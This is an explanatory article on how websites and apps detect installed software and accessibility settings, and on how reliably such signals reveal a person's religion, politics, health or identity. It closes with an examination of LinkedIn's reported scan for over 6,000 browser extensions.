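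Every bid request from a prayer app reveals to bidders that the person holding the phone has the app and is using it at that moment. The request often includes the phone's advertising ID and an approximate location. Companies that lose the auction receive the same information as the winner. Each request covers only one app, but the advertising ID lets a company link requests from many apps. Neither Android's filter nor Apple's limit on schemes affects this, because no app has to check whether another is installed.

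Files that hackers took from Gravy Analytics, a company that sold location data, were leaked in January 2025 and listed thousands of Android and iPhone apps. 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal* reported that much of the data appeared to come from bid requests, probably without the app developers' knowledge. Zach Edwards, an analyst at the security company Silent Push, said it seemed to be the first public proof that one of the largest data brokers used this source. According to an account quoted by 9to5Mac, the apps included Muslim prayer apps, Christian Bible apps and pregnancy trackers. The files do not show that Gravy sorted people by religion, but a buyer who had both the app's name and the phone's movements could have done so without a statistical model.

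### Hiding an app

Android users can delete their advertising ID, and iPhone apps need permission to read it. Without the ID, it is harder to combine bid requests from different apps, although each request still identifies the app it came from. Paying for a version without advertisements usually stops the requests. Dana could also use the party's website instead of its canvassing app, if the site offers the same functions, so that other apps would have no canvassing app to detect on her phone.

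People who need a particular medical app have fewer options. Pham and colleagues designed HideMyApp for them. It puts the sensitive app inside a container with a meaningless name, and other apps can detect only the container. This delayed the start of a medical app by less than a second in 90% of their tests. But it requires a hospital or similar organisation to run its own app store, and the researchers tested it on versions of Android that are now old.

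They also tried Android's separate user accounts, which should hide the apps in one account from those in another. On Android 9 and earlier, an app could still detect a program in a different account by looking it up by name. The researchers would have preferred Android to let users mark an app as sensitive, so that other apps would need a special permission to detect it.

### Programs on a desktop computer

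A program on a Windows computer can normally read the list of other installed programs from the system's registry, so users protect themselves mainly by being careful about what they install. Websites cannot read this list, but they can test for particular programs in other ways.

Desktop programs register URL schemes just as phone apps do. In May 2021 Konstantin Darutkin of the company FingerprintJS showed that web pages in Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Tor Browser could use these schemes to detect installed programs, a method he called *scheme flooding*. The page tried to open a link with a program's scheme, usually in a small extra window. If the program was installed, the browser asked the user whether to open it; otherwise it showed an error or did nothing. A script on the page could not read the browser's message but could infer the outcome from side effects, such as whether it still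 had access to the extra window.

Darutkin's demonstration tested for 24 common programs, including Spotify, Slack and Steam. Each test gives a yes or a no, so there are about 16.8 million possible combinations (2²⁴), though far fewer occur in practice because many people have the same popular programs. The results were the same in every browser on the computer, so a site could have connected someone's visits in Tor Browser, which is designed to keep people anonymous, with their visits in Chrome.

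None of the 24 programs reveals much about belief or health, but the method would have worked for any program with a scheme, such as Logos, a Bible study program that uses one for links to passages. The Tor Project fixed the weakness in June 2021, in version 10.0.18, by stopping its browser from passing links that use these schemes to other programs. Chrome already required a click or key press before each attempt, but Darutkin got around this safeguard by opening a PDF file between tests. Google's developers knew of the problem and were planning a fix when he published.

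Fonts are an older source of evidence. A web page can specify a font for some text, name a second font as a substitute, and measure the text's width. If the width differs from what the substitute would produce, the first font is probably installed. Office and design programs install their own fonts, so a font can reveal the program it came with. The font itself can also suggest a disability. OpenDyslexic, for instance, is intended for people with dyslexia, although a teacher or designer might also install it.

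Since 2018, Safari has limited pages to the fonts that come with the operating system and those the page supplies. Tor Browser uses its own fixed set. Firefox hides fonts the user has added in private windows or when strict protection is on. Chrome asks for permission before giving a page a complete list of fonts, but a page can still measure them one at a time.

### Accessibility preferences that pages can read

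Browsers pass on some settings that disabled people use, so that pages can adapt to them. W3C's *Media Queries Level 5* defines the main ones.

| Setting | What the page learns | Who might have it on |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced motion | The user wants less animation | People who get dizziness or migraines from movement; people who find animation annoying or want a faster computer |
| Contrast | The user wants more contrast, less contrast or a custom choice | People with low vision or sensitivity to light; people with a poor screen or in bright sunlight |
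| Forced colours | The browser is replacing the page's colours with a limited set, often from a Windows contrast theme | People with low vision or sensitivity to light; people who like the theme; developers testing a site |

Reduced motion is weak evidence of disability because many people without a disability also have a reason to turn it on. Forced colours is stronger evidence because it changes how nearly everything on the screen looks, and few people would accept that unless they needed it. None of the settings shows which condition a person has, and many disabled people use none of them. For example, a blind person who relies entirely on speech may have no reason to change the colours.

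A page can adapt to these preferences without sending them to the site. Its style sheet can contain one set of rules for people who want animation and another for people who don't, and the browser chooses between them on the user's computer. But the site can also record the choice. A script can read the setting and send it to a server, or the style sheet can load a different image for each group, so the image request reveals the preference even if the user has turned scripts off.

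Browsers can stop websites from inferring a disability from accessibility preferences only by withholding those preferences. Firefox's optional anti-fingerprinting mode, also used in Tor Browser, reports no preference for reduced motion or contrast, whatever the user has chosen. This helps someone with a balance disorder keep it private, but it also means websites show them the animations that make them ill.

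### Detecting a screen reader

Web pages have no equivalent setting that shows whether a visitor uses a screen reader. The browser passes a description of the page to the screen reader through the operating system, and the page receives no signal that this has happened. Flash, which Adobe stopped supporting at the end of 2020, was an exception because it had a function that reported whether a screen reader was active.

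A site can still look for indirect signs that a visitor uses a screen reader. Screen reader users often jump between headings or activate links without moving a mouse, so the page may receive a click with no pointer movement before it. A site can also include a link that is invisible on the screen but announced by screen readers, and record who follows it. These signs are unreliable because automated programs and people who control a computer by voice or keyboard can produce similar patterns. A screen reader user who navigates with the ordinary keys may also look like any other visitor.

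In March 2019, Apple's iOS 12.2 added a setting called Accessibility Events, which let websites detect assistive technology such as VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, and adjust to it. The setting was on by default. Blind users and accessibility specialists objected that it would reveal a user's disability to any site they visited, and Apple later withdrew it.

Phone apps face no such restriction. An iPhone app can check whether VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, is running. It can also check for Switch Control, which lets people with limited movement operate the phone with a button or similar device. iOS allows every app to make these checks, although it hides most of a user's apps from other apps. Android apps can similarly request a list of the *accessibility services* that are switched on, which are programs that can read the screen or operate the phone for the user, without needing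 the user's permission.

An active accessibility service does not always indicate a disability, because password managers and automation tools use the same system. But the list of active services distinguishes between them, and Android also reports whether touch exploration is on, which makes the phone read out whatever is under the user's finger. Few people other than screen reader users would leave this on. Banks also have a reason to check for active services, because malicious software can pose as one. Pham and colleagues note that accessibility services can see what other apps display on the screen.

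### Whether websites should know

Detecting screen readers could help websites work better for the people who use them. A map or a drawing program may need a different design for someone who cannot see it, and a developer who knew how many visitors used screen readers could more easily justify the cost of supporting them. In a 2014 survey of more than 1,400 screen reader users by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, about 78% were very or somewhat comfortable with letting websites detect their screen reader. The share rose to about 87% if detection led to better accessibility.

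W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* takes the opposite position, advising designers of browser features not to let pages detect assistive technology without the user's consent. Two blind specialists made similar arguments soon after the survey. Léonie Watson wrote that she did not want to disclose her disability to every site she visited. Marco Zehe, who then worked on accessibility at Mozilla, expected detection to bring back the separate text-only sites of earlier years, which their owners had often neglected.

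The survey supports detection less strongly than its percentages suggest. Its respondents were volunteers, and people who hide a disability from their employer may be less likely to answer a survey about it. The larger figure also depends on a promise that a browser cannot enforce, since a site could use the signal to record who is blind instead of to improve its design. Most accessible design does not need the signal. For example, a button with a proper text label works for everyone, even if the developer does not know who uses a screen reader.

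If a page needs a different mode for some users, it can let them choose it. Google Docs, for example, has a setting that turns on screen reader support. People who turn it on still reveal to Google that they probably use a screen reader, but they do so by choice, and the setting doesn't reveal this to other websites. However, each user has to find the setting, which is harder for someone who can't yet use the page.

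## From a list of software to a guess about a person

An observer that has detected an extension or app can usually learn its purpose from its store listing. Data on who installs it is much harder to get, and without that data the observer cannot tell how often its guesses about users are right.

### Sorting extensions by purpose

Karami and colleagues built Carnus to detect extensions, then used the store's descriptions to find out how many of the 29,428 detectable extensions would reveal something sensitive about a user. Their system translated foreign-language descriptions into English, discarded sentences that lacked a noun or a verb, and kept the opening passages, where developers usually explain what the extension does. It then sent the text to a Google service that sorts writing by topic.

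The service found a topic for 20,409 extensions. The rest mostly had very short descriptions. Computing was the largest group, with 7,652 extensions. News and politics had 238, health had 121 and religion had 105. The researchers checked 50 extensions from each of the last three groups by hand. The topic was right for all 50 political extensions, 43 of the health ones and 40 of the religious ones.

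Because the service had skipped nearly a third of the extensions, the researchers also searched the descriptions for keywords. They used public lists of religious and medical terms, after removing words such as "virus" that mean something else on the web. For politics, they wrote their own short list, which included "Brexit" and "Hillary Clinton". They checked every match by hand and then combined the results of both methods, counting each extension once.

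| Attribute | Found by topic | Found by word list | Word-list matches that revealed the attribute | Combined total | Installations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Political leaning | 238 | 340 | 307 | 387 | 406,869 |
| Health | 121 | 70 | 49 | 147 | 1,177,573 |
| Religion | 105 | 73 | 58 | 116 | 885,923 |

The combined totals include some mistakes. Of the 116 religious extensions, 105 came from the topic service, and a fifth of the extensions labeled religious in the hand-checked sample were mislabeled. If that rate held for all 105, about 21 would be wrong. The check also covered only the topic. An extension that displays headlines belongs under news and politics, but it reveals little about how its user votes. Both methods would also miss religious extensions with vague descriptions, which would make the totals too low.

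Even a correctly sorted extension can be weak evidence about its user. One extension in the health group helps people with dyslexia, and many of its users probably have it. Another lets people compare a photo of their skin with pictures of skin cancer. Perhaps its users are worried about a mole, but most may be healthy.

### Ethnicity from reviewers' names

Some extensions have an ordinary purpose but an unusual group of users. To find them, Karami and colleagues looked at each extension's reviewers. Chrome's store accepts reviews only from people who have installed the extension, and shows the name on the reviewer's Google account. The researchers compared these names with lists of names common in each country or ethnic group. Many names fit more than one group. "Deepika", for instance, is found mainly in India and Nepal.

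For each extension they then calculated the Shannon-Wiener index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species in a habitat:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of names linked to group i. The index is zero if every name is linked to the same group, and rises as the names spread more evenly over more groups. The researchers took a value below about 3.5 as a sign that one ethnicity predominated. A shopping extension called FlashSaleTricks scored 2.62. Its description was in English, but most of its reviewers had Indian names, and its website was aimed at Indian users. Someone who hid their location from websites could still reveal a connection with India by having this extension.

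By this measure, 12,754 of the detectable extensions had a predominant ethnicity. Many had too few reviews for much confidence, and only 2,593 remained when the researchers required at least 500 installations and 20 reviewers. Reviewers may also differ from other users, and a name is a rough guide to ethnicity. The researchers also estimated gender from these names, and found 1,448 extensions where more than 80% of reviewers seemed to be of one gender. For an extension just above that threshold, guessing the majority gender would be wrong for nearly one reviewer in five.

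Counting every kind of inference, Karami and colleagues concluded that 18,286 extensions, or 62% of those they could detect, reveal personal or sensitive information. Most of that total comes from inferences about language, ethnicity and gender. At most 650 extensions, about 2% of those detectable, concern politics, health or religion.

The experiment's larger limitation is that the researchers did not check any guesses against real users, partly for ethical reasons. They counted extensions whose purpose or reviewers point to an attribute, which does not show how many of the people who install them have that attribute.

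### How likely a guess is to be right

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a guess is right. For a faith F and an extension E, it is:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F)]

P(F | E) is the probability that a visitor who has the extension holds the faith. P(F) is the *base rate*, the share of all visitors who hold it. P(E | F) is the share of visitors who hold the faith that have the extension, and P(E | not F) is the share of other visitors who have it.

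Suppose that 1% of a website's visitors hold the faith, and 0.5% of them have the extension, compared with 0.002% of other visitors. Of ten million visitors, 100,000 would hold the faith, and 500 of those would have the extension. Of the other 9.9 million, 198 would have it. The probability that a visitor with the extension holds the faith is therefore 500 ÷ 698, or about 72%.

The result is sensitive to numbers that the website's operator probably does not know. If 0.01% of the other visitors had the extension instead of 0.002%, that would be 990 people, and the probability would fall to about 34%. An observer would need a very large survey to distinguish a rate of two people in 100,000 from a rate of ten.

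| Visitors who hold the faith | Other visitors who have the extension | Probability that a visitor with it holds the faith |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.002% | 72% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.002% | 99% |

In every row, 0.5% of adherents have the extension. The last two rows show how much the base rate matters. The extension is nearly conclusive evidence of the faith in a country where 30% of people hold it, but usually misleading where only 0.1% do. A company that tested its method in the first country and then used it in the second would get most of its guesses wrong.

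Whatever the base rate, the test finds only one adherent in 200, because the other 199 do not have the extension. For a visitor without it, the probability of holding the faith barely changes, dropping from 1% to 0.995%. A site could use the extension to identify some of its religious visitors, but not to compile a full list of them.

Detection errors weaken the guess further. If the site also wrongly reported the extension in one of every 10,000 browsers that lacked it, the 72% would fall to about 30%. A site can avoid this problem by requesting the extension's own files, but not by looking for changes to the page.

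Whether 34% is good enough depends on what the observer wants to do. An advertiser selling religious books would find it useful, because only 1% of random visitors hold the faith. But about two thirds of the people labelled as adherents would not hold it, and those errors would matter much more if the advertiser sold the labels to someone who screens job applicants.

### A test on real phone users

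One study, described in undated slides by Seneviratne and Seneviratne, did compare guesses about religion with people's own answers, using phone apps instead of extensions. Volunteers and paid online workers installed an Android app that uploaded a list of their other apps, and 231 of them also answered a questionnaire. The researchers trained a program to judge from an app's description whether the app was relevant to a trait, such as a religion. If a phone had at least one relevant app, they guessed that its owner had the trait.

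The researchers tested how well the method guessed religion on 79 users, covering Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. Its *precision*, the share of guesses that were right, was 90%. Its *recall*, the share of people with the trait whom it found, was 24%. That comes to roughly 19 correct guesses and two wrong ones. When the researchers required at least two religious apps, precision rose to 100%, but recall fell to 5%, or about four people, because many users had only one app related to their religion.

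The 90% is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the researchers combined the four religions into one result. If 80% of the users had been Christian, someone who guessed "Christian" every time would have been right 80% of the time. The 79 people also all appear to have followed one of the four religions. If so, the result doesn't count errors such as labelling an atheist with a Bible app as Christian. Precision could be lower in the general population, where many people have no religion.

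Still, much as in the Bayes example, a single telling app allowed fairly reliable guesses about a minority of users and revealed nothing about the others. Recall was much higher than the example's one in 200 because the program looked for any religious app rather than one particular extension.

### Who else has the software

People install software for many reasons besides the obvious one, and each raises P(E | not F). In the Carnus experiment, 62 of the extensions that matched medical words were related to health, but 13 of those were for doctors or web developers, such as a tool for designing sites that colour-blind people can use. Most users of such a tool are designers, so an observer that treated them all as colour-blind would usually be wrong.

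The exceptions include journalists, teachers and relatives who share a computer, as well as carers who set up a symptom tracker for someone else and researchers who install software from a group they study. People also change, and someone who has left a religion might keep its calendar app for years because nothing has prompted them to delete it.

Telling opponents from supporters is a particular problem in politics. An extension that mentions a politician may be for fans, or it may replace the politician's name with an insult, and a word list containing the name would match both. An observer who assumed that the name indicated support would mistake opponents for supporters, although the extension would still show that the user cared about politics.

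Users don't choose all the software on their devices. Seneviratne and Seneviratne found that phone makers and shops had installed apps in other languages, which could make the owner look like a speaker of those languages. The researchers removed the preinstalled apps they knew of but could not list them all. Guesses about language had a precision of 62% when based on one app and 86% when they required two. Guesses about who had young children were right 53% of the time with one app, because adults also play games labelled for children.

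A larger dataset shows how common such exceptions are for well-known apps. In *You Are What Apps You Use*, Malmi and Weber (2016) studied 3,760 Android users in the United States, whose attributes came from a market research panel. For each attribute, they compared equal numbers of people from two groups, such as married and single users. Among users of the dating app Tinder, 85% were single and 15% were married. In the comparison of men and women, 97% of the 79 people who used one period tracker were women.

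Because the groups were the same size, the Tinder figures mean that the app was 5.7 times as common among single people as among married people (85 ÷ 15). The chance that someone with Tinder is single also depends on the share of single people in the group. If only 30% of a company's customers were single, a customer with Tinder would have about a 71% chance of being single, assuming the app was as common among single and married customers as it was among single and married people in the study.

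### Guessing from the whole list

Most attributes have no single app that indicates them as clearly as a prayer app indicates religion. A shopping app or a football app doesn't establish its user's sex or age, but each may be slightly more common among men or women, or among younger or older people. A *classifier* is a program that learns to combine many such weak signals. Its developer gives it the app lists of people whose attributes are known, and it calculates how much weight to give each app.

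Malmi and Weber used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up the weights of the apps a person has:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability that the person has a trait, such as being male, and b is a starting value. Each x is 1 if the person uses that app and 0 if not, and w is the app's weight. The sports app ESPN had a weight of 0.81, which multiplies the odds that the user is male by about 2.2. Pinterest, an app for collecting pictures, had a weight of −1.03, which multiplies them by about 0.36. If the odds start even, a person with both apps has an estimated chance of about 45% of being male. The two weights nearly cancel out, so the guess would depend on the person's other apps. Users in the study had 82.6 apps on average.

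This approach can work even on people who have no single revealing app. If Dana deleted her canvassing app, an observer could still guess her politics from her news, game and shopping apps. The observer first needs labelled examples to learn from. A company can buy these from a survey panel, or use the profiles of customers who have filled in the relevant field.

The classifier guessed gender correctly for 82.3% of users and income, split at $40,000 a year, for 60.3%. The groups were equal in size, so random guessing would have been right for 50%, and apps predicted income only modestly better than that. For the half of users about whom the classifier was most certain, it could guess gender with 97% accuracy. An observer who acts only on confident guesses will therefore make fewer mistakes than the overall figure suggests.

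Rare apps improved the predictions a good deal. When Malmi and Weber used only apps that at least 10% of people had, accuracy for gender fell from 82.3% to 73.6%. More training data also helped, adding over ten percentage points as the training set grew from 100 to 2,300 people. Accuracy across all attributes was about ten points higher for users with 100 apps than for those with 20, but it was lower again for those with more than 150. Perhaps each app is less informative about people who try many of them.

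An earlier experiment shows why the baseline matters. In *Your Installed Apps Reveal Your Gender and More!*, Seneviratne, Seneviratne and colleagues guessed the gender of 218 users with about 70% accuracy. About 60% of the users were men, so the classifier was about ten percentage points more accurate than always guessing "male".

### Politics, morals and values

The studies of gender and income do not show that a classifier could infer someone's politics. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2019 paper, *Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours*. They asked 7,633 Americans about their politics, moral views and personal values, and recorded a month of their online activity. Only 2,625 of them shared phone data, including which apps they used, while the others shared their desktop browsing.

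The researchers measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC). For two groups, this is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not improve when a classifier always guesses the most common answer.

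| Attribute | Malmi and Weber | Kalimeri and colleagues, phone apps only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Age | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Marital status | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Having children | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Income | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Political affiliation | Not tested | 0.59 |

Some of the differences arise because Kalimeri and colleagues divided people more finely. They used six age groups, where Malmi and Weber used two, and classed people politically as Democrat, Republican, libertarian or independent. When they considered only Democrats and Republicans, the score rose to 0.70. A model with that score would rank a random Democrat and a random Republican correctly seven times out of ten, which is useful for targeting campaign advertisements but poor evidence about any one voter.

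Moral views were about as hard to predict. The best result from apps alone was 0.67, for what psychologists call purity, a concern with physical and spiritual contamination that includes chastity and self-control. A Bible app was among the strongest signs of a high purity score. For most personal values, such as benevolence or a wish for security, predictions from apps scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Kalimeri and colleagues described their results for morals and values as far from revealing a person's psychology.

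The study did not ask about religion directly or test for any disability. The closest it came to a health condition was whether people had weight problems, for which phone apps scored 0.58. These results suggest that a whole list of ordinary apps is a much weaker sign of politics or health than of gender. A single telling item, such as a prayer app, may reveal more about someone than all the other apps on their phone.

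A percentage improvement can make weak predictions look strong if the baseline isn't given. Frey, Xu and Ilic predicted life events from the smartphone data of more than 2,000 users, and reported precision that was on average 183.1% better than a random model's. If 10% of the random model's predicted events were correct, that improvement would raise the figure to about 28%, so most of the predictions would still be wrong.

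Language models make some of this work easier. Karami and colleagues needed a topic service, several word lists and many hours of checking, whereas a current model can read an unfamiliar extension's description and explain who might want it. It can also consider several programs together without a specially trained classifier. But a description doesn't show what share of people outside the suspected group also install the software, so a model that has only the description can produce a plausible guess but not a reliable estimate of how often such guesses are right.

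### How few programs single someone out

An observer can also use the list to recognise a person. Researchers measure this by *uniqueness*, the probability that a set of installed programs belongs to only one person in a dataset. Achara, Acs and Castelluccia (2015), in *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications*, calculated it for 54,893 Android users of Carat, a research app that recorded which other apps were running over seven months. Leaving out apps that came with the phone's system, the average user had 42 apps, and 98.93% had a list that nobody else shared.

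An observer often knows only some of a person's apps, so the researchers also measured smaller sets. They estimated that, of all the two-app combinations that at least one user had, 75% belonged to exactly one user. The share was about 95% for combinations of four apps and 99% for six.

The 95% figure for four apps is the share of four-app combinations that belong to only one person, not the share of people whom four apps identify. If nine people have only apps A and B, and a tenth has A, B, C and D, then five of the six possible pairs of apps belong only to the tenth person. By this measure, two apps are unique 83% of the time, even though nine of the ten people are indistinguishable. People with many unusual apps account for most of the combinations, and more than half of the apps in the Carat data each had only one user.

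Achara and colleagues also tried choosing a user at random and then choosing some of that user's apps. This gives popular combinations more weight, and it lowered the result by as much as 50 percentage points for small sets of apps and by less for larger ones. The right method depends on how the observer obtained its information. An advertising company whose code is mostly in popular apps would get a result closer to the lower figure.

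Uniqueness also declines as a dataset grows, because more people might share a combination. Android had about a billion users at the time. The researchers fitted a curve to their data to predict uniqueness in a larger population. They tested the same approach on the phone locations of a million people in a European city. When they fitted the curve to samples of up to 50,000 people, its predictions for larger samples were wrong by as much as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that their app dataset might be too small to estimate uniqueness among all Android users.

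A list of apps also goes out of date. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) followed the apps that 3.5 million people used over a year and found that people continually tried new ones and stopped using others. A tracker that compares today's list with one from last spring therefore has to allow for some changes, which makes it more likely to mistake one person for another.

### Uniqueness of browser extensions

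People usually have far fewer extensions than apps, so a complete list of their extensions is less likely to be unique. In *To Extend or not to Extend*, 39.29% of 7,643 Chrome users had a unique set of detectable extensions. The study's better-known figure, 54.86%, excludes the 2,169 people who had no detectable extensions. The share of users who were unique rose sharply with the number of extensions, from 7.39% of those with exactly one to 45.35% of those with two and 85.89% of those with three.

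These people were not typical internet users. The researchers had advertised the experiment on science and technology forums and in the press, and the participants' most common extensions were an ad blocker, a password manager and a tracker blocker. An earlier study of 854 online workers found that only 14.1% were unique, but its method could detect fewer extensions and its participants probably had different habits. In random groups of 854 people from the larger study, 49.6% were unique on average. The share of ordinary internet users whom a site could single out by extensions alone may fall between these two figures or outside them.

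A tracker does not have to test for every extension. Checking 485 well-chosen ones took 625 milliseconds and singled out 53.96% of the people who had at least one. If the tracker already has someone's list, it can look for that person by testing only for the few extensions that distinguish them from everyone else, and the absence of a popular extension can also help. These checks took less than ten milliseconds.

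Websites can combine extensions with other information. The same experiment also used weaknesses that existed in 2017 to test whether people were logged in to any of 60 websites, such as Gmail or Facebook. Of the people with at least one detectable extension and one detectable login, 89.23% had a unique combination of extensions and logins.

Someone who installs several privacy tools to avoid tracking becomes easier to recognise. The researchers nevertheless judged them more useful than harmful, because the tools block many of the companies that would track that person.

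### Putting a name to the guess

A unique list of installed software lets an observer recognise the same browser or phone again, but the observer has to get the person's name from another source.

Karami and colleagues showed that a site could use reviews in the extension store to identify a visitor. They collected 1.44 million reviews by more than 1.16 million people and treated each person's reviews as a partial list of that person's extensions. A site that detected the same combination in a visitor's browser could then look for the one reviewer who matched and get the name and profile picture on that person's Google account. Two randomly chosen extensions singled out a reviewer 77.5% of the time, and four did so 94.5% of the time.

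Few people are exposed to this attack. About 84,000 reviewers, roughly 7% of the total, had written about two or more detectable extensions, and 9,286 had written about four or more. The researchers also used Achara and colleagues' measure, which gives unusual combinations more weight. A site sees all of a visitor's detectable extensions but cannot determine which ones the visitor has reviewed, and some reviewers have since removed the extension they wrote about. The method cannot name people who have never written a review. The researchers did not try to identify anyone.

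Advertisers could also infer a person's religion from a list of apps. Achara and colleagues imagine that a company such as Twitter, which was then collecting lists of installed apps, removes users' names and shares the lists with an advertiser. The advertiser has code in four of a person's apps and already knows from that code that the same person has all four. If only one list in the shared data contains all four apps, the advertiser has found the person's complete list. That list might include a prayer app that never contained the advertiser's code. If one of the four apps has given the advertiser the person's email address, the advertiser can link its guess about religion to that address.

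The advertiser may not need a unique match. Suppose five records contain the four apps, and all five also contain the same prayer app. The advertiser cannot tell which record belongs to the person, but it still learns that the person has the prayer app. Removing names from a dataset of app lists therefore gives less protection than it seems to, even to people whose apps are fairly common.

Identifying a browser doesn't make the guess about its user more accurate. If Dana's image filter belongs to a relative who shares her computer, a tracker that recognises her browser on a hundred websites will repeat the same mistake on all of them. It may even assign the guess a higher probability if it counts each new detection of the filter as fresh evidence.

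The operator of a website where people log in under their real names can identify them without a unique list of extensions or a matching review. Detecting one extension is enough to link a guess about religion or health to a named person.

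## LinkedIn's scan for more than 6,000 extensions

Members of LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, log in under their real names, and their profiles usually give an employer and a job title. In early April 2026 an association called Fairlinked accused LinkedIn of secretly checking members' browsers for thousands of extensions, including some that suggest a religion, a political view or a disability. LinkedIn acknowledges that it looks for extensions but denies that it uses the results to infer anything sensitive.

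Fairlinked made the accusation in *LinkedIn Is Illegally Searching Your Computer*, a long report better known by the name of its website, BrowserGate. The association is registered in Germany and represents businesses and software makers that depend on LinkedIn. It called the scan one of the largest corporate espionage operations in modern history. It also alleged that LinkedIn sends the results to other companies and uses them to threaten people who have rival products.

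BleepingComputer, a security news site, ran its own test and found that LinkedIn's website loaded a script that checked for 6,236 extensions by requesting their files, according to beSpacific's *LinkedIn secretly scans for 6,000+ Chrome extensions, collects data*, which quotes its article. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn is spying on you, according to a new 'BrowserGate' security report* adds that the script also collected details of the device, such as its memory, screen resolution and battery status. BleepingComputer could not verify what LinkedIn did with the data or whether it shared them, according to a copy of the article on Fixed Intel. The scan is therefore well established, but the claims about its purpose rely mainly on Fairlinked's account.

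### What the code does

LinkedIn's scanning code runs in the visitor's browser, so anyone can inspect it with Chrome's developer tools. Fairlinked analysed a version from December 2025. The code contains a long list of extension IDs, each with the location of one file inside that extension. The script requests every file on the list, and each successful request reveals an installed extension.

The script can send all the requests at once or pause between them, and it can wait until the browser is idle. Fairlinked regards these options as ways to avoid notice, though they would also keep the scan from slowing the page. The scan runs only in Chrome and browsers built on the same code, such as Microsoft Edge. It would not work in Firefox, which gives extension files random addresses.

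A second part of the code, called Spectroscopy, searches the open page for the addresses of extension files. It can find extensions that are not on LinkedIn's list, but only if they have put such an address in the page. The code that Fairlinked reproduces looks only for addresses, so it does not support a claim, repeated by the marketing news site PPC Land, that Spectroscopy could detect an extension that changed a single pixel. If Dana's filter only hid a picture, Spectroscopy would miss the filter, although the file requests could still find it.

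Fairlinked's introduction describes another method, in which LinkedIn first tries to send each extension a message, but none of the code in Fairlinked's technical chapter does this.

The same script collects 48 characteristics of the device by Fairlinked's count, although one of the 48 is the collection process itself. They include the number of processor cores, the connected cameras and microphones, and whether the visitor is using a private window. They also include the installed fonts, which could reveal a font made for people with dyslexia. The list does not include the contrast and reduced-motion settings that some disabled people use.

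The script encrypts this description of the device and attaches it to the browser's later requests during the same visit, for example when the member runs a search or opens a profile. Fairlinked says the encrypted package also contains the extension results. Its excerpts show the script sending the extension IDs to LinkedIn in separate messages, but they don't show whether the package contains them too.

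The evidence that LinkedIn shares the results is weaker. Its page loads an invisible frame from HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic. The request that Fairlinked quotes contains a timestamp, some identifiers, a scrambled cookie and the word "scraping" (copying data from a website in bulk), but no extension IDs. HUMAN Security's own code could collect more once loaded, but the excerpt does not show LinkedIn giving the company the scan results.

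### How the list grew

By Fairlinked's count, LinkedIn looked for 38 extensions in 2017 and more than 6,000 by early 2026. Other counts also show the list growing quickly, but at different times. In February 2026, mdp's *LinkedIn checks for 2953 browser extensions* reported less than half of Fairlinked's count for that month. Random Chaos' *LinkedIn Fingerprints 6,000+ Chrome Extensions, Builds Device Profiles on Users*, a summary of BleepingComputer's article, gives a higher figure for early 2025 than Fairlinked gives for May 2025.

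| Date | Extensions on the list | Who reported it |
|---|---:|---|
| 2017 | 38 | Fairlinked |
| 2024 | About 461 | Fairlinked |
| Early 2025 | About 2,000 | BleepingComputer, according to Random Chaos |
| May 2025 | About 1,000 | Fairlinked |
| December 2025 | 5,459 | Fairlinked |
| February 2026 | 2,953 | mdp |
| February 2026 | 6,167 | Fairlinked |
| April 2026 | 6,236 | BleepingComputer |

One possible explanation is that different people received different lists. Fairlinked found switches in the code that let LinkedIn turn parts of its tracking on or off for selected groups of users. If the lists did differ, Fairlinked's statement that the scan runs on every page load for every Chrome user may also be too broad.

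Fairlinked attributes the growth to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open up to other companies' products. The European Commission placed LinkedIn under the law in September 2023, and Fairlinked believes LinkedIn responded by finding out who used those products. But by Fairlinked's own figures, most of the growth came after May 2025, more than a year and a half later.

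LinkedIn was also fighting scrapers in court during that period. *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that LinkedIn sued two software companies in October 2025 for allegedly copying members' data through millions of fake accounts. The case ended in September 2026 with a court order the companies had agreed to. The case supports LinkedIn's statement that scraping is a serious problem, but searching for extensions in real members' browsers would do little to stop scraping through fake accounts.

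### The sensitive entries

The list includes a real image filter like Dana's. PordaAI, which had about 5,000 users, blurs pictures and videos that are *haram*, or forbidden in Islam. Deen Shield, with 12 users, blocks forbidden and distracting websites and shows the Quran in new tabs. An extension called simplify, with 79 users, is marketed as a tool for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD.

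Fairlinked also names seven political extensions. Anti-woke warns users about companies it labels "woke", Vote With Your Money shows political donations by companies' executives and staff, and No more Musk hides content about Elon Musk. Political Circus turns politicians into clowns. The others are Anti-Zionist Tag, LinkedIn Political Content Blocker and NoPolitiLinked.

| Type of extension | Entries | Share of the 6,222 that Fairlinked examined |
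|---|---:|---:|
| Tools made for use with LinkedIn | 762 | 12.2% |
| Job search tools | 509 | 8.2% |
| Sales tools that compete with LinkedIn's own | 209 | 3.4% |
| Political extensions named in the report | 7 | 0.11% |
| Religious extensions named in the report | 2 | 0.03% |
| Extensions for neurodivergent people named in the report | 1 | 0.02% |

The ten named examples make up 0.16% of the list. The true share of sensitive extensions may be higher, because Fairlinked gives examples and not a full count. Up to 2.2% of the extensions that Carnus could detect concerned politics, health or religion, so a random selection of 6,222 from that collection would include up to 137 of them. The ten examples therefore don't suggest that LinkedIn sought out sensitive extensions, but they show that it did not exclude them.

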